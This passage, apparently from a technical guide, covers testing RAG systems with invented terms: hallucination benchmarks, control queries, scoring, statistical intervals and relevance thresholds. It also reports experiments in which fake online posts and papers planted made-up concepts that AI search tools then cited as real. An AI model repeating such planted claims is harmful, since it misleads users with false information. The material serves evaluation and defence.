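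Basing invented queries on terms from the system's own corpus also helps in a RAG test. If the tester changes one word in a real document's title, that document is the likely false match, and the search log will show whether the system retrieved it.

### Checking that nobody has used them

Recombining words often produces a real term by accident. Jung and Gonen generated 109,573 candidates and searched for each one, in four capitalization styles, in Dolma v1.7, a collection of 3.4 billion web pages, papers, books and other documents. They found 31,001 (28.3%), more than a third of them over 100 times. After discarding these and thinning out names that repeated the same pattern, they had 62,411 concepts, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were names of events, works and places.

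Absence from a large collection is good evidence that a term is invented, but it isn't proof. Dolma v1.7 stops in 2023, and an exact search misses other spellings. Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on 2,260 of the concepts. A model with Google Search flagged 104 of them (4.6%) as existing, and a search for rewordings found versions of 156 (6.9%) in Dolma. Leaving out either group barely changed the results, so a few mistakes in a long list have little effect on the overall rate. A tester with only 200 terms can check each one by hand.

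The tester must also search the system's own corpus, because a hospital's local name for a procedure may appear in the hospital's documents but nowhere on the web. The search has to match exact words, since a similarity search would return something for any term.

For an earlier benchmark, *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 propose 1,000 terms on 20 topics, then searched the web for each in quotation marks. They kept the 784 terms that returned no results. Each question combined an invented term with a real one. They chose some of the real terms by comparing embeddings of Wikipedia titles, which itself produced forced matches. For "Turbo-jump dribble", a made-up basketball move, the embedding comparison returned the song "Jump, Jive an' Wail".

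GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer to only 5.7% of the questions with an invented term, and the best score of any model, on a smaller sample, was 11.67%. These figures aren't comparable with PhantomBench's, because the models were older and an answer also failed if it mishandled the real term in the question.

### Wording the questions

PhantomBench's main score is the hallucination rate, the share of replies in which the model doesn't abstain. Jung and Gonen tested six widely used open models. The average rate was 16.2% when they asked whether a concept existed (for example, "Does the term 'X' actually exist?") and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. For the medical collection that includes "urodynamic carotid stenosis", their results average 16.2% for questions about existence and 37.1% for questions about meaning.

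The gap between the two questions was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the four commercial Gemini models in the test. On a subset of 1,060 invented terms, it accepted 67 (6.3%) when asked whether they existed and explained 441 (41.6%) when asked what they meant. The three older models had rates between 33% and 41% on the second question, so the newest model did not improve on them.

A test that only asks whether terms exist would therefore overstate how well most systems perform. Most of the test questions should ask what a term means, as a patient with a garbled referral letter would ask what urodynamic carotid stenosis is. Questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other concepts also drew more false answers than questions about dates and places, perhaps because they allow a wider range of plausible replies.

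The table gives hallucination rates on the same 1,060 terms for models of different sizes and for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Asked whether it exists (%) | Asked what it means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 |
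| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 |

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models did better up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse. The large Llama model explained almost twice as many invented terms as the small one. A builder who switches to a bigger model should run the test again.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but their benchmark doesn't compare a model with an otherwise identical version that lacks reasoning. The reasoning models had high rates on "what does it mean" questions, but Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, had a higher rate than any of them, at 87.3%. Within GPT-OSS, more reasoning went with fewer false answers. However, the medium setting ran out of space on about a fifth of these questions, and the rates cover only finished replies. If every unfinished reply had ended in a false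 answer, the medium setting's rate would have been about 52.5%, still slightly below the low setting's. For questions about places, three quarters of the replies were unfinished, so that comparison is not informative. A tester should count unfinished replies separately.

Medical training didn't reliably help either. Averaged over four types of question, MedGemma 4B had a rate of 47.2% on invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B had a higher rate than the model it came from, 76.0% compared with 66.8%.

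### Adding the corpus and recording the search

All these rates describe what models do from memory. In a RAG test, the system searches its usual corpus with its usual settings. For every query, the tester should record the question as typed, any rewritten version, the retrieved passages with their scores and order before and after reranking, the full prompt, and the reply. Without the rewritten query, nobody could tell whether the passage on bladder tests was retrieved because of the word "urodynamic" or because a model had guessed at a definition when rewriting the question.

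The tester should also run the same questions with the search switched off, to see which errors the model makes from memory alone.

### Real terms as controls

A system that declines every question would get a perfect score on invented terms. Some of PhantomBench's best scores may partly reflect a general tendency to decline. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined invented terms most often, but they also tended to decline more questions about common, real terms. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel saw a similar trade-off in most of their models. So half of the test queries should be about real things that the corpus covers, and these should come from four groups.

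Common terms, such as "carotid stenosis", show whether the system still works on ordinary queries. Jung and Gonen defined a common concept as one that appears at least 500 times in Dolma.

Rare terms, which Jung and Gonen capped at 15 appearances, are a harder control. A carotid web, a thin shelf of tissue inside the carotid artery, is real, although it sounds less like a diagnosis than "urodynamic carotid stenosis" does. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the models' abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with their rates on rare ones, but only at 0.31 with their rates on common ones. Jung and Gonen see this as a benefit, because researchers can then use invented terms in place of rare ones. It is also a warning for anyone building a RAG system, since a change that makes the model decline more invented terms may make it decline more rare diseases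 too. The search should help the model distinguish the two, because the corpus contains a passage on carotid webs and none on urodynamic carotid stenosis. Testing with rare terms shows whether the system uses that difference.

The third group is true synonyms, such as "carotid artery narrowing", and the fourth is misspellings, such as "carotid stenosys". A system that avoids false equivalences by requiring an exact match will fail on both groups.

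A tester with more time can add real terms that the corpus doesn't cover. For these, the system should reply that the documents contain nothing on the subject, but not that the subject doesn't exist.

### Scoring the replies

Besides the yes-or-no score, Jung and Gonen sorted replies into six categories. Five count as abstention:

- The model says that it is unsure or doesn't know the term.
- It treats the term as a mistake and describes a similar real one.
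- It asks for more context.
- It breaks the phrase into parts and guesses.
- It doesn't supply the detail in the question but still writes as if the concept exists.

In the sixth category, the model answers as if the concept is real. A RAG test should count the last kind of abstention as a failure. For example, a reply that nobody has recorded when urodynamic carotid stenosis was discovered would count as an abstention, but it would leave a patient believing that this invented disease is real.

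PhantomBench does not measure silent substitution. In one of Jung and Gonen's examples, the question is about "deathinducing excitation" and the model describes the death-inducing signaling complex. The benchmark measures made-up information about invented concepts, but this explanation is about a real one and may be entirely correct. Jung and Gonen still consider such a reply undesirable.

Jung and Gonen also had trouble finding these cases automatically. Among the replies already marked as hallucinations, 3,656 never repeated the invented name exactly. They tried to pick out the substituted name in each reply and measure how much its spelling differed from the invented one. When the difference was large, the method often picked out the wrong words or caught replies that told the user about the switch, so they left a proper count to future work.

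A RAG test has to check for silent substitution, because a similarity search nearly always gives the model a real concept with a similar name. The search log makes scoring easier, since the scorer can compare the name in the question with those in the reply and the retrieved passages.

A scoring sheet can have one entry for the search and one for the reply. The examples in this table are possible replies to "What is urodynamic carotid stenosis?"

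| Entry | What the scorer finds | Example | Verdict for an invented term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced match (search) | The log contains a real document about something else | The carotid stenosis passage, ranked first | Record it, but don't count it as an error by itself |
| Stated equivalence (reply) | The reply says that the two names mean the same thing | "It is another name for carotid stenosis." | Fail |
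| Silent substitution (reply) | The reply describes the real concept and doesn't mention the change | "Carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck." | Fail |
| Made-up account (reply) | The reply describes the invented concept as a separate real thing | "It narrows the artery and disturbs bladder control." | Fail |
| Labelled suggestion (reply) | The reply says the term isn't in the documents and offers a real one | "I found nothing under that name. Did you mean carotid stenosis?" | Pass |
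| No-match answer (reply) | The reply says only that nothing corresponds to the term | "The documents contain nothing on this." | Pass |

"Stated equivalence" is a neutral label because the same reply can be right or wrong. It is a false equivalence for an invented term but the correct answer for "carotid artery narrowing." Scorers can therefore fill in the reply entry without knowing which group a query belongs to, so their expectations are less likely to affect the result. Each reply is then judged against the list of which terms are real. An abstaining reply can still contain other errors, which need a separate check.

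Two people can read a few hundred replies, but PhantomBench had far too many for that, so Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. To validate it, four people labelled 120 replies as abstaining or not, and the judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace any one of them. The six finer categories were harder to label. Agreement between the judge and people was 0.42, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the people was 0.41. The sheet above also requires fine distinctions, so anyone who uses a model to fill it in should have people label a good sample first.

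### An example with 400 queries

Suppose a hospital tests its system with one question about each of 200 invented terms and 200 real ones, with 50 of the real terms from each control group. The search has no minimum score, so it returns forced matches for all 200 invented terms. People score the replies about the invented terms and count 58 labelled suggestions, 78 no-match answers and 64 failures. These numbers are illustrative.

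| Result | Count | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented terms, stated equivalence | 22 of 200 | 11.0 | 7.4–16.1 |
| Invented terms, silent substitution | 30 of 200 | 15.0 | 10.7–20.6 |
| Invented terms, made-up account | 12 of 200 | 6.0 | 3.5–10.2 |
| Invented terms, all failures | 64 of 200 | 32.0 | 25.9–38.8 |
| Common terms, wrongly declined | 0 of 50 | 0.0 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Rare terms, wrongly declined | 8 of 50 | 16.0 | 8.3–28.5 |
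| Synonyms, wrongly declined | 2 of 50 | 4.0 | 1.1–13.5 |
| Misspellings, wrongly declined | 4 of 50 | 8.0 | 3.2–18.8 |
| Real terms, all wrongly declined | 14 of 200 | 7.0 | 4.2–11.4 |

The intervals use the Wilson score method, which *CogniLoad* (2025) writes out as

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of queries and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the hospital repeated the test many times with fresh terms of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

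The textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is simpler but fails when a rate is near 0% or 100%. For the common terms it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, but 50 queries can't prove that the system never declines one. Wilson's method gives an interval from 0% to 7.1%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on simulated tests and recommend Wilson's or a simple Bayesian alternative for small tests. With 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

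Small tests have given misleading rankings. HypoTermQA's best score, 11.67%, came from a sample with 60 invented-term questions, so it represents seven good answers. The second-place model had five. The Wilson intervals, roughly 6–22% and 4–18%, overlap too much to support a ranking.

The test would have been weaker if the hospital had got its 200 replies by asking four questions about each of 50 invented terms, because a system that accepts a term in one question will probably accept it in the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on real benchmarks with grouped questions, the correct standard error could be over three times the naive one. Different invented terms can also form a group in a RAG test. If ten of them lead to the same carotid passage, the system will tend to pass or fail on all ten together, so the terms should have many different nearest neighbours.

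If the hospital changes its prompt, it should rerun the same queries and compare the replies one by one. Suppose the new version fixes 24 of the 64 failures but gets 10 other invented terms wrong, so the total falls to 50. Treating the two runs as unrelated tests gives an improvement of 7 points, with an interval from about −2 to 16, which includes no change. Pairing the results, so that only the queries whose result changed count, narrows the interval to about 1 to 13 points. These are textbook intervals and only rough at this sample size, but they show how much precision pairing adds.

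A model judge adds another source of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical correction from medical screening:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In this test, *p̂* is the rate the judge reports, *q*₁ is the share of true cases it catches, and *q*₀ is the share of other replies it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a judge, rather than people, had reported the 15% rate of silent substitution. The hospital checks the judge on 150 replies that people have labelled, and it catches 30 of 50 silent substitutions and wrongly flags 2 of the other 100. The corrected rate is (0.15 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), or about 22%. Lee and colleagues' interval formula, which also allows for the limited number of labelled replies, gives a range of about 12% to 34% for the true rate.

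A judge that misses many silent substitutions can make a system look much safer than it is. It may also miss more of them in one system's replies than in another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises testers comparing two systems to check the judge separately for each, and to state which sources of uncertainty an interval covers.

### Test terms that stop being invented

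Once somebody writes about an invented term, a search for it can return pages that discuss it. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* and other reports describe how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a disease called bixonimania and wrote about it in fake research papers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the papers contained obvious jokes, such as thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still presented the disease as real. NDTV reports that researchers in India then cited the fake papers in the journal Cureus, and that the chatbots' answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment. If someone used "bixonimania" as a test term now, the results would depend on which of these pages the search returned.

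In a larger experiment, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this can happen. Their paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, covers ten products that search the web and write an answer with links, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and several Chinese services. Southern (2026) reported on the paper for Search Engine Journal on October 19, 2026, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

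Liu and colleagues invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced cavitation, the formation of bubbles, in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. Before publishing anything, they asked all ten products about it and confirmed that none gave a substantive answer. They then posted articles about it on nine public sites that the products often cited, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese platforms. The articles contained distinctive details, such as the 94.7% figure and the name of a fictional institute, so if one of these appeared in a later answer, it had almost certainly come from the posts.

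Within seven days, eight of the ten products had cited the posts, including all four English-language products. From the day a product first cited the posts, an average of 62.9% of its answers cited them (129 of 205), and 32.2% contained a marker. These rates exclude the days before the first citation and the two products that never cited the posts, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would have seen the false claim. They also don't measure whether an answer presented the protocol as real, since an answer can cite a page and describe its claims as doubtful.

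Two other topics did less well. Three products cited posts on whether AI will replace junior programmers, a subject with plenty of existing pages, and three cited posts about an invented keyboard. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more invented topics and only three posts on each, nine of the ten turned up in at least one product's answers. The original posts were deleted after 11 days, but Doubao, a Chinese service, was still citing the ones about the Cactus Gravity Protocol four days later.

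The search found false pages about the exact thing in the question, so these answers aren't forced matches. The one topic that failed, an invented "aroma storage box", looks more like a forced match. Liu and colleagues think the products misread or rewrote its name and retrieved pages about other things.

A tester could also use markers like Liu and colleagues' in a private test, by adding a harmless made-up detail, such as a fictional reference number, to a test copy of the carotid stenosis passage. If that detail appeared in a reply about urodynamic carotid stenosis, the model must have used the passage. Its absence would prove less, since a model can use a passage without repeating every detail. In their experiment, answers cited the posts about twice as often as they contained a marker.

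The safest approach is to generate new terms for each round of testing, keep the list private and repeat the existence check on the day of the test. Jung and Gonen plan to release their generating program so that others don't have to depend on a fixed list. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" is already a poor test term for any system that searches the live web, because the PhantomBench paper describes it as non-existent. If a search returns the paper, the system may pass only because it found evidence that the term is invented, which it wouldn't find for a new term.

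## How to set a relevance threshold and what it can achieve

A builder can use a set of real and invented queries to look for a relevance threshold, a score below which the system discards a passage. If no passage reaches the threshold, the search returns nothing and the system can report that to the model. In the toy corpus, a threshold of 0.95 would work for the running example. The carotid passage scores 0.89 for "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and 1.00 for "carotid stenosis", so the system would discard it for the invented term and keep it for the real one. In working systems, the scores for real and invented terms rarely separate this cleanly.

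### Why a score is not a probability of relevance

In *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search*, Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to choose an embedding model for a collection with no labelled test questions, such as a hospital's. They point out that the scores are not probabilities, and that their distribution differs between models and, within one model, between queries. No single threshold can therefore mark the score below which a document is more likely to be irrelevant for every query. They gave this as a reason for ruling out a method and did not measure it, but later measurements agree with them.

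Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six widely used encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The encoders ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, but their scores covered very different ranges.

| Encoder | Pairs scoring at least 0.8 (%) | Share of those that people also rated at least 0.8 (%) | The same share after calibration (%) |
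|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5 | 73.4 | 80.3 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9 | 63.9 | 85.0 |
| bge-base | 41.8 | 52.3 | 84.9 |
| e5-base | 82.6 | 29.6 | 84.7 |
| gte-base | 84.5 | 29.0 | 82.8 |

Pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another, so a threshold of 0.8 copied from a tutorial could be strict or nearly useless, depending on the encoder.

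For the last column, Tacheny fitted a curve for each encoder that converts its cosine *s* into an estimated human rating:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The numbers *a* and *b* come from 5,749 other rated pairs. Converting scores this way makes it much easier to reuse a threshold with another encoder. However, the converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets rated under different instructions. The curve also always rises, so calibration keeps scores in the same order, and an invented query that outscored a real one before will still do so afterwards.

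Unrelated texts can also score well above zero, because encoders place their embeddings in a narrow range of directions. Loghmani (2026) writes in *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* that unrelated content typically scores between 0.3 and 0.7 with many encoders. In such a system, the passage on visiting hours might score 0.5 for a question about arteries.

Results also vary widely between queries. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied fixed thresholds to snippets from NeuCLIR, a collection of news and other documents. A threshold of 0.50 kept an average of 76% of the relevant snippets, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across queries. At 0.60, the average fell to 43% and the standard deviation was 15 points.

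Small changes to the threshold can matter even within one search. In an example from *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking agents, a threshold of 0.60 kept three passages and 0.65, the benchmark's default, kept one. At 0.70 the search returned nothing, although the query was well aimed, because the best passage scored 0.697. The fact-checking pipeline in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) was most accurate at a threshold of 0.4, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 0.5. Each threshold may be right for its own system, but neither is a good starting point for a different one.

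### How an invented term can outscore a real question

Unlike "urodynamic carotid stenosis", real questions often include words that medical documents don't use. Suppose a patient asks, "When can my wife sit with me while I'm in for my waterworks?" The answer is in the passage on visiting hours, but the question also contains "waterworks", which is slang for the urinary system. In the toy corpus, its embedding might be (0, 2, 3), meaning that it is partly about the bladder and mostly about everything else.

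The search correctly ranks the visiting hours first, with a score of 0.83. But the invented term scores 0.89 against the carotid passage, so any threshold high enough to reject the invented term also rejects the patient's question. Real queries can also score low for reasons other than unusual wording. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes some real entities as "blind spots", which an embedding-based search often leaves out of its top results even for related queries.

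In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured how much this overlap matters. They built a RAG system on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The system applied a threshold, usually called a gate, to the score of the top passage. They tested it with three groups of 100 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset: questions that the passages answered, questions on topics that the passages covered but without an answer there, and questions on seven articles that the researchers had left out.

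| Type of question | Average top score | Stopped by the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 9 |
| Covered topic, no answer | 0.56 | 28 |
| Article left out | 0.44 | 88 |

The gate, set at about 0.50, was good at recognising questions about missing articles. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen question about a missing article 97% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, and 0.5 is chance. For questions whose topic was covered but whose answer was not, the AUROC was only 0.68.

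The test included no invented terms. In a medical corpus, though, a question about "urodynamic carotid stenosis" is much more like a question on a covered topic than one about a missing article, so the chance that the threshold stops it is probably closer to 28% than to 88%.

These figures also overstate what the gate added, because the models were told to decline when the passages held no answer. Without the gate, they already declined 91–99% of the questions about missing articles. Many of the queries that a threshold catches most easily would have been declined by a well-instructed model anyway. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added the gate to the system's other safeguards, it raised the share of declined questions on covered topics by 3 to 7 points and cut correct answers by 2 to 8 points, depending on the model and its settings.

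### Choosing the cut-off

A threshold has to be set for the system's own encoder, corpus and users. The hospital in the earlier example already has 200 real and 200 invented test queries from the same field of medicine. It can use half of each group to choose the threshold and set aside the other half.

For every query, the hospital records the top passage's score, then plots the scores for real and invented queries on the same axis. If the two distributions barely overlap, a threshold between them will work well. If they largely coincide, no threshold will work well, and the hospital needs another signal. The table gives illustrative results for 100 real and 100 invented queries.

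| Top score | Real queries | Invented queries |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.60 or higher | 80 | 10 |

A threshold of 0.50 would keep 98% of the real queries and stop 40% of the invented ones. A threshold of 0.55 would keep 90% and stop 70%, and one of 0.60 would keep 80% and stop 90%. The choice depends on how bad it is to stop a real query or let an invented one through, and on how often users ask about things that don't exist.

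The hospital then tests the chosen threshold, unchanged, on the queries it set aside, because a threshold chosen to suit one set of queries will usually perform better on that set than on new ones. Even if the test gave exactly the same result, some uncertainty would remain. If the threshold stopped 70 of 100 invented queries and kept 90 of 100 real ones, the Wilson method would give ranges of about 60% to 78% for invented queries stopped and about 83% to 94% for real queries kept.

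The wrongly stopped queries should also be checked. If most of them contain rare terms, misspellings or synonyms, the threshold is mainly wrongly blocking users with uncommon wording or illnesses, and an overall rate of 90% would not show this.

A new encoder, a changed chunk size or an added query-rewriting step always requires a new threshold, because each changes the scores. Growth in the corpus can also require one, which is easier to overlook. Adding passages never lowers a query's top score, because the old passages are still there, but it can raise the top score of an invented query towards or above the threshold. If the hospital added a leaflet on bladder trouble after carotid surgery, with a toy embedding of (2, 1, 0), the top score for "urodynamic carotid stenosis" would rise from 0.89 to 1.00.

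As a shortcut, some builders derive candidate thresholds from the corpus alone. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) describes a system whose builders measured the distances between all the embeddings in its database. They tested three cut-offs, the mean distance and one standard deviation either side of it, and kept the one that gave the best retrieval. This adapts the threshold to the encoder and corpus, but distances between documents don't show how close an invented query will be to the nearest document.

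### Setting a threshold without invented queries

Builders often have only real questions to set a threshold with. In *Investigating Distributions of Telecom Adapted Sentence Embeddings for Document Retrieval* (2024), Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues developed a method for this situation at the telecommunications company Ericsson. They had 5,167 questions about technical standards, each with one correct sentence in the corpus, and wanted the highest threshold that would not noticeably reduce accuracy.

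Their method uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same data. For each sample of questions, the program retrieves the top k sentences per question and records the lowest similarity score overall. A threshold below that score would remove none of the retrieved sentences in that sample. The percentiles of these lowest scores across many samples become the candidate thresholds.

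The program then tests each candidate threshold by setting every score below it to zero and recalculating how often the results still include the correct sentence. It chooses the highest threshold whose accuracy is not statistically different from the accuracy with no threshold.

The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 across eight versions of two encoders, so a threshold can't be copied from one version to another. Training an encoder on telecom questions lowered its threshold from 0.78 to 0.56 in one case and from 0.50 to 0.43 in another.

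"Not statistically different" is a lenient standard because the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy were between 12 and 20 points wide. One encoder met it even though its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.5%. Every question also had an answer in the corpus, so the method limits the harm to real queries but doesn't measure how many invented ones the threshold would stop. The hospital could use the method to find the highest threshold that keeps accuracy on real queries acceptable, then run its invented queries to see how many that threshold stops.

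### Why most stops can be wrong

A threshold that keeps 90% of real queries and stops 70% of invented ones can still stop more real queries than invented ones. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the hospital's system receives 1,000 queries and 50 of them are about things that don't exist. The threshold stops 35 of those 50 and lets 15 through. It also stops 95 of the 950 real queries. Of the 130 queries it stops, only 35, or 27%, are invented.

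The general formula is

$$\text{share of stops that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

where *π* is the share of queries that are invented, *s* is the share of those that the threshold stops, and *r* is the share of real queries that it keeps. With half the queries invented, as in the hospital's test set, the same threshold would be right 87.5% of the time. The drop to 27% comes entirely from the mix of queries, so the hospital should estimate that mix by reading a sample of its query log.

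The other thresholds from the hospital's table give these results for the same 1,000 queries.

| Threshold | Real queries stopped | Invented queries stopped | Invented queries that pass | Stops that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | – |
| 0.50 | 19 | 20 | 30 | 51 |
| 0.55 | 95 | 35 | 15 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 190 | 45 | 5 | 19 |

The hospital has to decide how many wrongly stopped questions it would accept to keep one invented query from passing. If it would accept fewer than about one, it shouldn't use a threshold. If it would accept one to five, a threshold of 0.50 gives the lowest weighted total of errors. The best threshold is 0.55 from five to nine and a half, and 0.60 above that.

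An invented query that passes the threshold doesn't always lead to a false answer, which weakens the case for a strict threshold. In the earlier illustrative test, 32% of forced matches led to a false answer. At that rate, 50 invented queries would produce 16 false answers with no threshold and about 5 with a threshold of 0.55. The threshold would prevent about 11 false answers but block 95 real questions, or eight to nine for each false answer prevented. The true trade-off might be somewhat better, since the threshold would remove the least convincing matches, but a fixed 32% rate could equally understate the failures among the 15 matches that remain.

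These numbers suggest that a low score should usually trigger a further check, such as a second search or a closer look at the passage, rather than an immediate refusal. A hospital that gets few queries about invented concepts could refuse outright only when the score is very low.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set their gate using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of labelled examples into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. They sorted the top scores of *n* answerable calibration questions from lowest to highest and used the score at position *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down, as the threshold, where *α* is the accepted error rate. For the hospital's 100 real queries and an error rate of 10%, this is the tenth-lowest score. A new real query then has at least a 90% chance of passing.

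If the new query comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. It falls below the tenth-lowest score in at most 10 of the 101 cases, or 9.9%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the calibration queries and the new one could swap places without changing the statistics. The hospital would break this assumption if it calibrated on doctors' questions and then opened the system to patients, or if it kept using an old threshold after the corpus changed.

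The guaranteed rate is an average over both queries and possible calibration sets, so a threshold set from one calibration set can do worse. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis split their data at random 2,000 times. The gate kept 91% of answerable questions on average, but 77% or less in the worst 2.5% of splits.

Results can also differ widely between kinds of query. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee holds on average over all inputs. Suppose doctors send 80% of the hospital's queries, and the threshold keeps 95% of theirs but only 70% of the patients'. The overall rate is the guaranteed 90%, but patients lose 30% of their questions. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.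 The hospital could calibrate separately for doctors and patients if it has enough test queries from both.

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the method to individual snippets. They defined the distance between a query and a snippet as one minus their cosine similarity, and kept a snippet if this distance was no greater than

$$\hat{\tau} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest distance among } n \text{ relevant snippets}$$

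where the brackets mean rounding up. The filter met its targets on two collections. With a 10% error rate on NeuCLIR, it removed 35% of the retrieved text, and a measure of the answers' factual quality rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70. But the threshold it produces is still one fixed number for all queries. Conformal prediction chooses that number so that the average comes out right, and the large differences between queries remain.

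These guarantees don't limit how many invented queries get through, because the calibration uses only relevant examples. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's gate met its target for answerable questions but let through 72% of the unanswerable questions on covered topics. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins (2026) found that a related guarantee held when the data were exchangeable and the search had retrieved relevant evidence, which doesn't exist for an invented term.

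The hospital could instead calibrate on invented queries. Suppose it finds the top score for each of 100 invented queries, sets the threshold at the 96th-lowest, and passes only queries that score higher. Then at most 5% of new invented queries will pass, provided they are exchangeable with the test terms. That is doubtful, because the hospital generated its terms with a program and patients garble words in their own ways. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many real queries such a high threshold would stop. In the illustrative table, it would stop more than 20%.

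Conformal guarantees are easy to overstate. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) first describes its guarantee as the chance of including the true chunks, and then as a guarantee that a chunk above the threshold comes from the right source. The second claim doesn't follow from the first because, as in the hospital's base-rate problem, it also depends on how many wrong chunks pass the threshold.

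### The gap between the first and second results

Because scores vary so much between queries, a builder might subtract the second result's score from the first's to measure how far the first result stands out. The subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers all of a query's scores by the same amount.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested this on rare diseases, comparing several signals by letting a retrieval system answer only the 10% of cases in which it was most confident. When the raw top score was used to measure confidence, 45.8% of those answers were correct, compared with 81.0% when the gap between the top two scores was used. Subtracting the average score of all candidates also removes the shared shift but reached only 47.9%, so most of the improvement seems to come from knowing how close the runner-up is.

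*The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports a similar advantage on searches that require reasoning, across all 11 retrieval models tested. Failed searches tended to have flatter scores, with many documents about equally close to the query.

Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, went further and trained a classifier on 24 features, most of them describing the shape of the score list. One feature is the share of the range of the top ten scores that lies between the first and second:

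$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_{10}}$$

The classifier was built for a document search at the Czech nuclear regulator, where an AI model had written 500 test queries on topics missing from the documents. The top score alone couldn't distinguish these from answerable queries (AUROC 0.489). The classifier reached 0.934 and took two milliseconds per query, compared with 0.864 and six seconds for a language model that looked at the retrieved pages.

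The top score failed here, whereas Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured 0.97 for it on missing articles. The two tests used different encoders, and the Czech system searched page images, so either could explain the difference. Five of the classifier's 24 features describe the query itself, such as its length and punctuation. If the AI model wrote the unanswerable queries in a slightly different style, the classifier could have learned that style. On a separate set of eight document collections, the classifier's average AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706 when it was tested on a collection it hadn't trained on.

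An invented term with one close real neighbour is a hard case for all these signals, because its score list isn't flat. In the toy corpus, the carotid passage stands out almost as clearly for "urodynamic carotid stenosis", with a gap of 0.26, as for "carotid stenosis", with a gap of 0.29. The question about visiting has a gap of only 0.24. The gap can also mislead in the other direction, because an ordinary question about carotid stenosis will have a gap close to zero if the hospital has five similar leaflets on it.

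### Checking for the exact term

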